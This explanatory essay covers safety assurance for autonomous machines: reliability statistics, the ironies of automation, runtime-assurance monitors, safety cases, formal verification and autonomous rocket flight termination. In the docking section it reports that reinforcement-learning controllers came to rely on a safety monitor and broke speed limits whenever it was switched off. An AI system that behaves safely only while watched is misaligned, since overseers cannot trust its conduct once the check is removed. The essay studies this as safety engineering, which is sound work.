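If nobody can specify the correct behaviour completely, a natural alternative is to run the machine for a long time and count the failures. We can use simple statistics to work out how much can be concluded from that count.

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run is unlikely, so a clean run is evidence that p is small. To claim a limit on p with 95% confidence, a tester finds the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

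(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e^(−np). Taking logarithms gives np = 2.996, so

p ≈ 3/n

To show 99.9% reliability (p of at most 0.001), the exact equation requires ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,995 trials in a row without a failure. By the same reasoning, if a system runs continuously for T hours without a failure, the tester can claim a failure rate below about 3/T per hour. If one failure occurs in those T hours, the limit rises to about 4.7/T. The boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3 for continuous operation is 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, and showing that rate takes 3 × 10⁷ hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years.

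*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies the same failure model to software whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. One copy that just met this limit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running together would take an average of 114 years to produce one.

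Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean test says about the future. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the probability of running for a further time t after a clean period t₀ is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is therefore a 50:50 chance of another 1,000. Rushby applies this in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems* to an airliner type whose fleet will fly about 10⁹ hours after perhaps 10⁵ hours of testing. Based on the tests alone, the formula gives the fleet about a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing its service life without a failure.

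These targets are more reasonable than they sound. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, at a rate of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, which raises the overall risk.

Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the wait by much. In one data set that Butler and Finelli analysed, removing a few bugs cut a program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to below 0.001. But the frequent bugs appeared first, and the rest took longer and longer to find. By extrapolation, the program needed 23 corrections to reach the target, and finding the last bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years. Each repair can also introduce a new fault. Repairing a trained model usually means training it further, which can change its answers on inputs it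 previously handled correctly.

Low-demand safety functions are much easier to test. Showing that the tank meets its target of 5 × 10⁻³ failures per demand takes about 600 demands without a failure, and engineers can raise the level and watch the valve that many times. The tests are also representative, because one demand on the valve is much like another. A robot moving among people has no such set of demands to repeat. If it operates without failure in one warehouse, that supports a claim about similar warehouses, but nobody has a reliable way to use that record to support a claim about a street.

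### What simulation and prior evidence can add

Simulation solves the problem of time, because ten thousand simulated robots running at normal speed would collect 3,400 years of experience in about four months. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on their earlier paper and agree that cheaper, faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical. The remaining doubt is whether we can trust the simulator and the *oracle*, the means of deciding whether each response was correct.

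For the tank, an oracle only has to compare a number with a limit. For a robot, it can usually check whether the robot stopped by using the simulator's record of where each person is. But the simulator can include only the kinds of people and objects its programmers thought of, and its images may lack whatever confuses a real camera. A simulator with no cyclists, for example, cannot show how a car responds to them, however long it runs. Simulation is therefore good for finding faults and measuring performance in known situations, but a claim based on it about the overall failure rate can be no stronger than the evidence that the simulated world resembles the real one.

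The other way around the testing limit is to start with good reasons for confidence. Rushby explains how this works for ordinary aircraft software. Let q be the probability that the software has no faults at all, and f the probability that it fails on a given demand if it does have faults. The probability of surviving n demands is then

q + (1 − q)(1 − f)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first does not. If close scrutiny of the requirements, design and code justifies 90% confidence that the software is free of faults, the software has at least a 90% chance of surviving any number of demands. Experience can then strengthen the second term in stages. Flight tests provide evidence for the first six months of service with a few aircraft, and those six months provide evidence for the next six with more.

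The argument fails at its first step when a component is learned. Engineers get their confidence from requirements and a design they can inspect, but Rushby points out that with machine learning they have only the training data.

The evidence for conventional software is also weaker than it looks. Suppose a company has used the same development method on ten projects and all ten products have met their targets. If we start with no prior opinion, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use gives the next product a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success after n successes, so the eleventh has an 11/12 chance. A one-in-twelve chance of missing the target is high for equipment that may kill someone. Mathematical proof helps, but it applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

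If a trained model keeps learning in service, the safety evidence also goes out of date. Alves and colleagues consider it infeasible with current methods to revalidate a whole vehicle after every small change.

### The person who takes over

The last assumption is that a competent person is there to back up the machine. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why automation undermines it. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, with examples from aircraft. Designers may see operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but they leave operators the tasks they do not know how to automate. Operators must then watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argues that people are badly placed to do either.

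Skill in manual control fades without practice. Experienced operators change a process smoothly with a few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct repeatedly. An experienced operator who has spent long enough watching a machine may perform like an inexperienced one. When the operator takes over, something has probably already gone wrong, so the task requires more skill than usual.

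Knowledge also fades, and an operator needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to intervene suddenly doesn't have that time. Bainbridge adds that the first automated plants benefited from operators who had learned their skills on manual ones, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

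Monitoring the machine is no easier. Vigilance experiments show that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little happens. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge calls the monitor's task impossible when the computer was installed because it makes better decisions than a person, since the person then has no good basis for judging which of its decisions to reject.

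The remedies have their own difficulties. Operators can practise on a simulator, but not for faults that nobody has imagined. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge recommends a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the largest investment in training. More recently, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend the argument in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, saying that the usual remedies, including training and procedures, can also make the original problem worse.

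All of this was true of automatic systems decades ago, but autonomy makes the problem harder. The operator often cannot predict what the machine will choose, and there may be no usable explanation for a trained network's choice. The handover is also likely to come in situations too unusual for the machine to handle.

Regulators still want the human backup. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop about inspection robots with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including those for nuclear power and civil aviation. Participants expected evidence that included guarantees that operators can intervene when needed. They also listed operators' reduced awareness of the situation among the main challenges. A stop button alone can't guarantee intervention, because the operator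 may not notice in time that it is needed.

### A difference of degree?

There is a good case that autonomy changes less than the preceding arguments suggest. Both 1993 papers are about ordinary programs that people write from specifications, and neither depends on machine learning. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 itself recognises that testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. Regulators and manufacturers have accepted such systems anyway. In Britain, the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor had to fail on no more than one demand in 10⁷. Littlewood and Strigini note that the requirement for a later design was a hundred times stricter, although the methods for showing that a system meets such a requirement had not improved to match. They also find it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still do not agree on what reliability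 its recommended practices achieve.

Incomplete specifications are not new, as the silent water alarm and the airbag show. Some autonomous machines also suit existing methods quite well. One robot discussed at the British workshop inspects a room that contains radioactive material. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a conventional control system for driving and a separate software agent that checks compliance with the safety requirements and acts if the robot violates one. Engineers verify the agent by mathematical proof, which is possible because its rules are explicit. The case relies on a detailed map of the inspection points, a charging station outside the room and radiation levels that stay stable once the robot is at work. These restrictions make the robot's surroundings nearly as well known as the tank's.

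This defence works for planners with written rules, which reviewers can read and prove things about, as they can with other complex software.

The argument works less well for learned components. Engineers could never test complex fixed software enough to show a rate of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, so they relied on scrutinising its specification and design, though the results were hard to express as a number. A learned component lacks much of that specification and design. Its measured error rate is also often high. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of trained models on common classification tasks at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, even after developers apply many of the usual precautions. The SIL 4 target is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per demand. The experimental network that helped to rank the rover's paths has an error rate within Adler and Klaes's range.

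The comparison is not exact, because the SIL figures apply only to random hardware failures. A robot also takes many pictures of the same person, so one misreading need not cause an accident, although a coat that causes a misreading in one picture may well do so in the next. Still, the gap is so wide that designers cannot expect to close it by improving the model. The workshop participants wanted the amount of evidence to match the complexity of the robot's function, which fits the view that autonomy is a matter of degree, but they also wanted tests to show that the robot's safety system is independent of its AI.

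## How can a decision-maker be kept safe when it cannot be fully verified?

Engineers can place a simpler, verifiable component between the decision-maker and the machine, an approach called *runtime assurance*. A monitor checks whether each action the decision-maker chooses would bring the machine too close to danger. If it would, a switch hands control to a fallback that engineers have verified by classical methods. The safety argument then depends on the monitor, the switch and the fallback, and hardly at all on how the decision-maker makes its choices.

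### From Simplex to an aviation standard

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the idea in 2001 in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with the example of sorting a list. Bubble sort is slow but simple enough to prove correct. Engineers can also use a faster sorting program that is too complicated to verify, provided that it can only rearrange items and not add, delete or alter any. A checker reads through the result once to confirm the order, and a timer limits the wait. If the result is wrong or late, bubble sort does the job instead, so the list always comes out sorted, even if the unverified sorter is a person.

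Control commands are harder to verify, because often no checker can tell whether a steering angle is correct. Sha's *Simplex architecture* therefore uses a weaker test. It rejects a command if it might lead to a state that the simple controller could not stabilise. An accepted command may still be poor, but the simple controller can recover from it. Crenshaw's (2008) doctoral thesis, which Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

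Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight control software is complex and gives optimised control over a wide range of conditions. A second controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the second can handle.

The name is older than the 2001 paper. The paper *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces it to a 1998 paper on upgrading control software while it is running. In 2013 researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) applied the term "run time assurance" to the same idea. The standards body ASTM published its first standard on the subject, F3269, in 2017 for unmanned aircraft. ASTM lists the second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), as active.

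The standard covers any "complex function" that developers did not build to accepted aviation practices, whether it is a trained model or an off-the-shelf part. Developers surround it with a safety monitor, a switch, one or more fallbacks ("recovery functions") and an "input manager" that checks the data the other parts use. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that these surrounding parts must meet the level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed. The most demanding requirements therefore still apply, but to simpler software. Developers can also change the complex function after certification with less rework.

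ASTM warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function. The more often the function needs the fallback, the more often the fallback will fail. A fallback that fails once in every 1,000 uses will fail about once in 1,000 years if it is needed once a year, but about once in three years if it is needed every day.

### When to switch

A monitor that waits for a safety rule to be broken acts too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The paper distinguishes the *constraint set*, the states that break no rule at this moment, from the *safe set*, the states from which the machine can keep obeying the rules. The monitor must therefore hand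 over control while the fallback can still keep the machine safe from its present state.

For the car, the fallback is full braking. If the brakes give a deceleration a, a car at speed v stops within v²/2a, so at a distance d from the wall it is in the safe set when

v² ≤ 2ad

A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. At 26 metres from an obstacle it is still in the safe set, but if the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the car will be 2 metres closer by the next check and unable to stop in time. The monitor therefore has to predict the state one step ahead. If the controller's command would put the car outside the safe set by the next check, braking must start now.

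The ASTM standard sets this margin with two limits. The system must never cross the outer limit, and the monitor switches to the fallback at the inner one. The gap between them must leave enough time for detection, switching and recovery. After a switch, the fallback may bring the system back inside the inner limit and return control, or it may stay in charge between the two limits. If the system crosses the outer limit, the runtime assurance has failed.

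The complex controller can also be a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student who lost consciousness in May 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It needed only the aircraft's predicted path and the terrain, not the reason for the dive.

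All of this assumes that a safe fallback exists. A ground vehicle can usually stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle and a spacecraft can coast in a safe orbit. ASTM requires designers to work out where some monitor can detect misbehaviour and where some fallback can recover from it, and to permit operation only where the two regions overlap. The rule suits a delivery drone, which can stay on the ground in bad weather, but it would not have helped Air France 447, which was already in the air when it lost its airspeed readings.

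The calculation also relies on a model of the machine, and Hobbs and colleagues note that the guarantee is invalid if the real machine differs significantly from that model. On a wet road that halves the deceleration to 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to stop instead of 25, so a monitor that assumes dry brakes will switch much too late. Designers can plan for the worst road they expect, but then the monitor will intervene earlier than necessary on dry roads.

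### A speed limit for docking

AFRL's work on spacecraft docking shows how a monitor performs with a learned controller. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks by trial and error in simulation. Each network steers a 12 kg spacecraft, which starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from a passive one. It succeeds if the spacecraft comes within 20 metres of the target at less than 0.2 m/s, and arriving any faster counts as a crash.

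The monitor enforces a speed limit that falls as the distance d shrinks:

v ≤ 0.2 + 2nd

Here n is the average angular speed of the orbit, 0.001027 radians per second, which corresponds to one orbit in about 102 minutes. The limits at the farthest starting point and at the edge of the docking region are

- at 150 metres: 0.2 + 2 × 0.001027 × 150 = 0.508 m/s;
- at 20 metres: 0.2 + 2 × 0.001027 × 20 = 0.241 m/s.

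Another cap, of 10 m/s in each direction, never takes effect in this set-up because an attempt ends if the craft goes beyond 200 metres, and at that distance the distance rule already limits it to 0.61 m/s.

The monitor's speed limit at 20 metres is above 0.2 m/s, the maximum speed for a safe docking. A craft can therefore stay within the monitor's limit throughout its approach and still crash by the study's definition, so the network has to do the final braking.

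The condition for switching holds here by a wide margin. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) derives the thrust needed to enforce this kind of limit, using a slope of 4n instead of 2n. With a slope of 2n, its formula gives a required deceleration of about 0.0026 m/s² at 150 metres. A thrust of 1 newton on a 12 kg craft provides 0.083 m/s², about 30 times as much. Any craft within the limit can therefore stay within it, so the safe set is the same as the constraint set. The two sets differ for the car, because its only rule is not to touch the wall.

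Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 networks, using ten random seeds for each combination of settings. They varied the learning algorithm, the type of monitor, whether the monitor was active during training, and whether the network lost points for speeding or for triggering the monitor. They tested each trained network 100 times with the monitor on and 100 times with it off. The table gives average results for two-dimensional docking with one of the two learning algorithms and a monitor that checks the speed limit directly.

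| Training | Docked, monitor on | Docked, monitor off | Violations per attempt, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 |
| No monitor, penalty for speeding | 67% | 68% | 1.1 |
| Monitor, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Monitor, penalty for triggering it | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |

A success rate is not enough to judge whether a network is safe. With the monitor off, the networks in the third row docked 83% of the time, but they broke the speed limit on about two-thirds of the steps in an average attempt. During training, the monitor had braked for them, and nothing in the scoring encouraged them to slow down. Adding a small penalty to the score each time the monitor intervened nearly eliminated the violations.

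With a different type of monitor, which simulates the fallback's path before deciding, networks trained without a penalty docked 92% of the time with the monitor on and 34% with it off. Adding the penalty narrowed the gap to 73% with the monitor on and 46% with it off, and removed the gap in three-dimensional docking. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that networks sometimes become dependent on the monitor, and that the random seed partly determines whether they do. A dependent network can't serve as a second line of defence, because it will probably misbehave as soon as the monitor fails.

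The monitor also cannot make a poor controller competent. In the same set-up, the other learning algorithm docked in at most 6% of attempts, however it was trained and whether the monitor was on or off.

These were simulations in which the network and the monitor both had perfect information about position and speed. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) reports a successful test of a learned controller and monitor on real quadrotors that mimicked spacecraft motion, though the task was inspection rather than docking.

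### The monitor's own sensors

Real sensors can give the monitor and the controller wrong readings at the same time. Suppose the docking craft is 50 metres away but its range sensor reads 150. The monitor will allow speeds up to 0.508 m/s when the true limit is 0.303 m/s. If the controller uses the same reading, the craft will approach too fast and the monitor will not detect it.

ASTM's input manager is meant to catch such errors. It rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading above 360 degrees, and compares readings with each other and with known models of motion. A range that jumps by 100 metres in a second would fail this check, but a slow drift might pass unless a second sensor of a different type gives a conflicting reading. The two-channel tank system had the same problem of shared failures, and the remedy there was also to use different equipment.

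A monitor can be simple only if simple instruments can measure the danger. They can measure a rocket's position and speed, which is why rocket engineers can rely on an independent flight termination system. A monitor that keeps a robot at a safe distance from people must first detect them, so its designers again face the difficulty of specifying a person. I don't think runtime assurance can solve this except by using a cruder limit, such as stopping the robot when anything enters a zone.

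### What caution costs

Engineers usually cannot calculate the whole safe set, so they certify a smaller region inside it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a weight on a damped spring whose position and speed must both stay between −1 and 1. They certify an ellipse that covers about 69% of the permitted states. Some of the remaining 31% are also safe, but the monitor would switch to the fallback there.

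The alternative is to simulate the fallback from the present state each time, which avoids defining the safe region in advance. In the comparison by Dunlap and colleagues, a monitor of this kind took about 11 times as much computing time as the simplest one. It also "chattered", switching rapidly between the two controllers. Another design changes the command only as much as needed to keep the craft safe, so it intervenes more smoothly. It took 3.25 times as long as the simplest monitor when the engineers defined the safe region in advance.

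Recent work tries to recover some of the lost performance. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) gives a mobile robot several verified fallbacks instead of one. The system works out the safe region for the current conditions and can switch fallbacks during a recovery, so the unverified controller has more room to operate. It kept the robot safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults and when a controller trained to imitate examples made mistakes.

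A machine can avoid every accident and still fail at its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier monitors for cars focus on immediate safety, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Its framework also checks whether a command would leave the vehicle able to reach its remaining checkpoints within its budget and without entering a restricted area. This goes beyond safety in the strict sense, but operators are likely to switch off a monitor that keeps stranding their vehicles.

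### Safety cases

Someone still has to argue that the monitor's limits are right and that the hazards it doesn't cover are acceptable. A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers often draw it as a tree in which each claim splits into smaller claims until every branch ends in evidence.

The University of York has published a method called AMLAS for building this argument for learned components. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides reusable patterns for the argument and a process for producing the evidence while developers build the model. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. It describes six stages, which together produce 34 items of evidence.

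One claim for such a brake might run as follows, with invented numbers.

1. *The car stops before it hits a pedestrian in its path.* At 50 km/h, with a deceleration of 7 m/s² and a delay of half a second, it needs about 21 metres.
2. *The network detects pedestrians at 25 metres and misses no more than one in 1,000.* It must do so in all the lighting, clothing and postures that the operating domain includes.
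3. *The test data represent those conditions.* The evidence is a count of test scenes for each condition, including wheelchair users and people crouching.
4. *The trained network meets the requirement on data it was not trained on.* The evidence is a log of 3,000 independent encounters without a miss, which supports the claim with 95% confidence.

The fourth claim rests on an ordinary measurement. The third is weaker because it depends on someone having thought of the right conditions. Writing the argument down lets a reviewer find the gap and ask, for example, how many of the scenes were at dusk, although it does not make the evidence stronger.

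*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes AMLAS as guidance for offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples before use. The docking networks learned by trial and error, so a developer would have to adapt AMLAS before applying it to them.

York's other method, SACE, deals with the whole machine. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes it as an eight-stage process for building a safety case for an autonomous system in a complex but known operating domain. Engineers derive the safety requirements by analysing the system in its surroundings. For the emergency brake, they would use SACE to produce the first claim, including the reasons for choosing 50 km/h, and AMLAS from the second claim onward. The restriction to a known domain matters because neither method will produce a requirement about cyclists if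 the analysis never considers them.

### What a proof can establish

Formal verification proves mathematically that a description of a system has a stated property in every case the description allows. It suits decision-makers with written rules. For example, a robot that inspects a radioactive room might base its choices on four yes-or-no inputs: whether the battery is low, the radiation is high, the exit is blocked and a person is present. A program can check all 16 combinations. It might confirm that the robot always chooses to leave when the radiation is high and the exit is clear. It might also find that no rule applies when the exit is blocked, which ordinary testing could easily miss. The same principle applies to real systems, although their memory and timing make the number of cases grow quickly.

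Such a proof can serve as evidence in a safety case. *ACCESS* (2024) presents a safety case for an autonomous underwater vehicle that includes a formal model of its safety controller and the results of verifying it. The vehicle's other components can then be more complex, as long as the safety controller can override them.

The proof covers how the robot chooses given its inputs, but not whether those inputs are true. If the radiation sensor sticks at a low reading, a robot proven to leave when the reading is high will stay in the room even when the radiation is high.

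Engineers can sometimes prove properties of neural networks too. The three-dimensional docking networks are small, with six inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units. It would be useful to prove that, for every position and speed in a certain range, the commanded thrust keeps the craft within its speed limit. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge work on provably safe networks, but think such systems are often too complex for rigorous guarantees.

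A network that recognises pedestrians is hard to verify partly because of its size, but also because there is no complete specification to prove it against. Engineers can instead try to prove that small changes to a particular image will not change the network's answer. Such a proof would rule out errors caused by changing a single pixel in that image, but it would not show that the original answer was right.

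## How did rockets come to decide on their own destruction?

A rocket that veers off course may carry hundreds of tonnes of propellant towards a town. Large rockets therefore have a *flight termination system*, which uses explosive charges to cut open the propellant tanks so that the rocket breaks up before it can reach anyone. The system works like the runtime monitors in aircraft, except that its fallback is to destroy the rocket. For about half a century, the monitor included a person on the ground.

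Bull and Lanzi's *An Autonomous Flight Safety System* describes the arrangement that they and their NASA colleagues wanted to replace. Precision radars tracked the rocket and sent the data to computers at a control centre, where a safety officer followed its progress. If the rocket went astray, the officer sent a command through a high-powered transmitter to receivers on board, which set off explosive charges. Radar and radio need a clear line of sight, so a long flight required more stations along the route, with backup equipment and a secure network to connect them. These services cost about $500,000 for each launch attempt of an Atlas or Delta rocket, and tests of the onboard equipment added $200,000.

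The officer also needs time to decide. Jonathan O’Callaghan, writing in *Aerospace America*, quotes an estimate of three to five seconds from Brian Hall of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. To see what can happen in that time, consider the *predicted impact point*, the place where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped now. If we ignore the air, the curve of the Earth and the height already gained, a rocket climbing at 45 degrees with speed v would land at a distance of

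v²/g

where g is 9.81 m/s². At 2,000 m/s the distance is 408 km. If the engines add 20 m/s every second, it grows to 433 km after three seconds and 450 km after five. The impact point therefore moves 25 to 42 km while the officer decides, although the rocket itself travels only 6 to 10 km.

Even a quick safety officer can act only on data that reach the ground. On 25 May 2017, Rocket Lab launched its Electron rocket for the first time, from New Zealand. Four minutes into the flight, at an altitude of 224 km, it lost contact with the ground. Nobody could confirm that the rocket was on course, so a safety officer ended the flight. O'Callaghan reports that Rocket Lab later traced the lost telemetry to a programming error in the ground equipment.

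### NASA's onboard design

Some rockets could already destroy themselves without a command. Bull and Lanzi mention certain Russian launchers and the Israeli Arrow missile, which checked simple quantities such as pitch, yaw and compass direction against preset limits. American safety specialists considered these checks adequate only for flights over very remote ocean. Starting in 2002, a NASA team tried to build an onboard system that could do the officer's entire job.

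The design starts with navigation. GPS gives an accurate position, but radio noise, jamming or the rocket's own exhaust can interrupt it. Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, need no outside signal, but their errors build up over time. A combined system uses GPS to correct these errors and the inertial sensors when GPS is interrupted. Before using a reading, the software checks that the message is intact, recent and plausible. It then compares the sensors with each other and rejects any that disagree with the main group.

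Each flight computer uses the accepted readings to predict the impact point, then checks that point and other data against four classes of rules that engineers loaded before launch.

- A *parameter threshold rule* compares a quantity with a limit. It can detect erratic flight, a stage that fails to ignite or a rocket that is too slow.
- A *map boundary rule* tests whether the rocket or its predicted impact point is inside a closed curve on the map, such as a line around an island.
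- A *gate rule* tests whether either point has crossed a line. The line can move during the flight.
- A *green-time rule* covers the loss of navigation data. It works out whether the rocket could break a containment rule during the time without valid data.

The least obvious rule, green time, limits how long a rocket can fly without good readings. Suppose the last good reading put the impact point 60 km from a boundary, and the rocket could move that point by at most 6 km per second. The point would then need at least ten seconds to reach the boundary, even if the rocket turned straight towards it when the data stopped. If good readings return in that time, the flight can continue. A rule can also set a marker instead of ordering destruction. For example, crossing a gate can set a marker that brings another rule into force.

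The system can have up to four flight computers, housed in two separate boxes. A computer that detects a lasting violation first sends an "arm" signal and then a "fire" signal. Two separate voting circuits collect these signals, and each controls its own path to the explosives. With three computers and a requirement for two votes, for example, one faulty computer could not destroy a rocket that was flying safely or block the destruction of one that was not. Voting cannot correct a mistaken rule that all the computers share. The system has its own batteries and works independently of the rocket's guidance, so it can detect that the rocket is off course even when the guidance computer has calculated the wrong position.

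### The destruct timer

A single bad reading should not destroy a rocket, so the software waits until a violation has lasted for a set time. A failing rocket may wobble back and forth across a limit, so a simple timer that starts at each violation and resets when it ends would lose the record of the previous violation each time.

Bull and Lanzi's timer counts up during a violation and counts down when there is none. It never goes below zero, and an upper cap keeps a long violation from producing a count that would take too long to clear. The system arms when the count passes one threshold and fires when it passes another, the destruct threshold. Bull and Lanzi do not give the speed of the downward count, so this example assumes it equals the upward one. If the destruct threshold is 1.0 second and the rocket violates a rule for 0.7 seconds, is clear for 0.3 seconds and then violates it again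 for 0.7 seconds, the count rises to 0.7, falls to 0.4 and passes 1.0 during the second violation, so the system fires.

| Time since first violation began | Situation | Up-and-down timer | Resetting timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 s | First violation ends | 0.7 s | 0.7 s |
| 1.0 s | Second violation begins | 0.4 s | 0 s |
| 1.6 s | Second violation continues | 1.0 s | 0.6 s |
| 1.7 s | Second violation ends | 1.1 s | 0.7 s |

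The up-and-down timer passes the threshold just after 1.6 seconds and destroys the rocket. The resetting timer never gets beyond 0.7 seconds, however many times the rocket repeats the pattern.

The method can also miss repeated violations. If a rocket alternates between 0.7 seconds of violation and 0.7 seconds without one, the count returns to zero each time and the rocket keeps flying. A slower downward count would catch this pattern, but would also make the system more likely to destroy a rocket that was recovering.

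The wait also uses up some of the time that automation saves. Hall puts the decision time of an autonomous system "at the millisecond level", but a one-second threshold deliberately adds a second. In the earlier example, the impact point moves about 8 km in that second, so the rule-writers have to set the limit at least that far from anything it protects.

### From test flights to a requirement

The first test flew on a two-stage research rocket in New Mexico on 5 April 2006. As in all the planned tests, the team did not connect the system to explosives. They gave one flight computer rules that allowed a normal flight, and the other three rules that the flight would break: one placed a gate across the planned path, one protected an imaginary island, and one required a third stage to ignite. The first computer issued no destruct commands, and the second issued one for each broken rule. This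 showed that the software followed its rules in flight, in cases where the team already knew the correct result.

The second test, on 21 March 2007, was less predictable. The system flew on a Falcon 1, an early SpaceX rocket, which failed to reach orbit. Both computers issued the arm and fire signals because the rocket had violated a moving gate rule that the team had written to catch erratic flight. At most launch sites, a safety officer would have judged whether the flight was "obviously erratic". The result is good evidence that a written rule can detect a real failure, but weaker evidence that the rule matched an officer's judgement, since the team had not tried to agree its rules with the launch range.

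The US Air Force first relied on an onboard system for the launch of a Falcon 9 from Florida on 19 February 2017, as General Jay Raymond confirmed in Air and Space Forces Magazine. The system had already flown on several missions in "shadow" mode, as a backup to the manual system, according to Spaceflight Now's *Auto-destruct system seen as a key to ramping up launch tempos*. Wayne Monteith, who commanded the range and had approved the change, later told O'Callaghan that the launch was "very tense".

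Onboard destruct systems appealed to the Air Force largely for practical reasons. Ground teams often took 72 hours to set up their equipment for a different rocket. A launch with a manual destruct command used about 16 of the range's systems, while one with an onboard system used about five, according to an estimate in Air and Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*. SpaceX also planned to land two boosters in Florida at the same time, which a manual system might not have been able to handle.

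In November 2019, Raymond wrote a memorandum calling for all launches to be autonomous by the start of the 2026 fiscal year, as Defense Daily (2020) reported. *Flight Termination System*, Vandenberg Space Force Base's web portal for launch companies, gives the same deadline, requiring users of the Eastern and Western Ranges, in Florida and California, to move to an autonomous system by 1 October 2025. The portal lists resilience, lower costs and capacity as the reasons. The base's safety office works with each company to adapt the general standards to its rocket, and some standards may not apply. People also remain in the control room, as companies must still supply data for a safety display on launch day.

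The older method was still in use a few years before the deadline. The Space Force remotely destroyed Firefly's first Alpha rocket when it tumbled over California's coastal waters in September 2021, according to TechSpot's *Space Force blows up malfunctioning Firefly rocket during its first flight* (2021). In Japan, ground controllers destroyed the first H3 rocket in March 2023 after its second stage failed to ignite. They sent the command almost 14 minutes after lift-off, according to the Japanese space agency JAXA's failure report, *H3ロケット試験機1号機打上げ失敗の原因究明に係る報告書* (2023). Saving a few seconds probably matters little when a rocket is coasting over the ocean and clearly will not reach orbit.

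### Certifying the software and the rules

In NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024), the engineer Lorraine Prokop examined the only onboard system that the Space Force had approved at the time. Its software has three parts:

- the *Core Autonomous Safety Software*, which evaluates the rules and which several types of rocket use or plan to use;
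- a *wrapper*, which connects the core to the equipment on a particular rocket;
- the *mission data load*, a file that contains the rules for one flight.

With this division, engineers don't have to certify a new program for every launch. They can examine the core thoroughly once, then concentrate on the wrapper for each type of rocket and the rules for each mission. But a fault in the core could affect every rocket that uses it, much as a shared failure could affect both of the tank's channels. Vandenberg's portal includes a comparison of each release's known capabilities and deficiencies.

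Each new mission data load goes through a validation campaign, for which the portal provides a timeline and a template of test cases. Bull and Lanzi had planned a similar campaign, in which they would feed simulated GPS and inertial signals to the real hardware and randomly vary the rocket's path and performance over many unattended runs. The system should let the rocket fly on every acceptable path and destroy it in time on every dangerous one.

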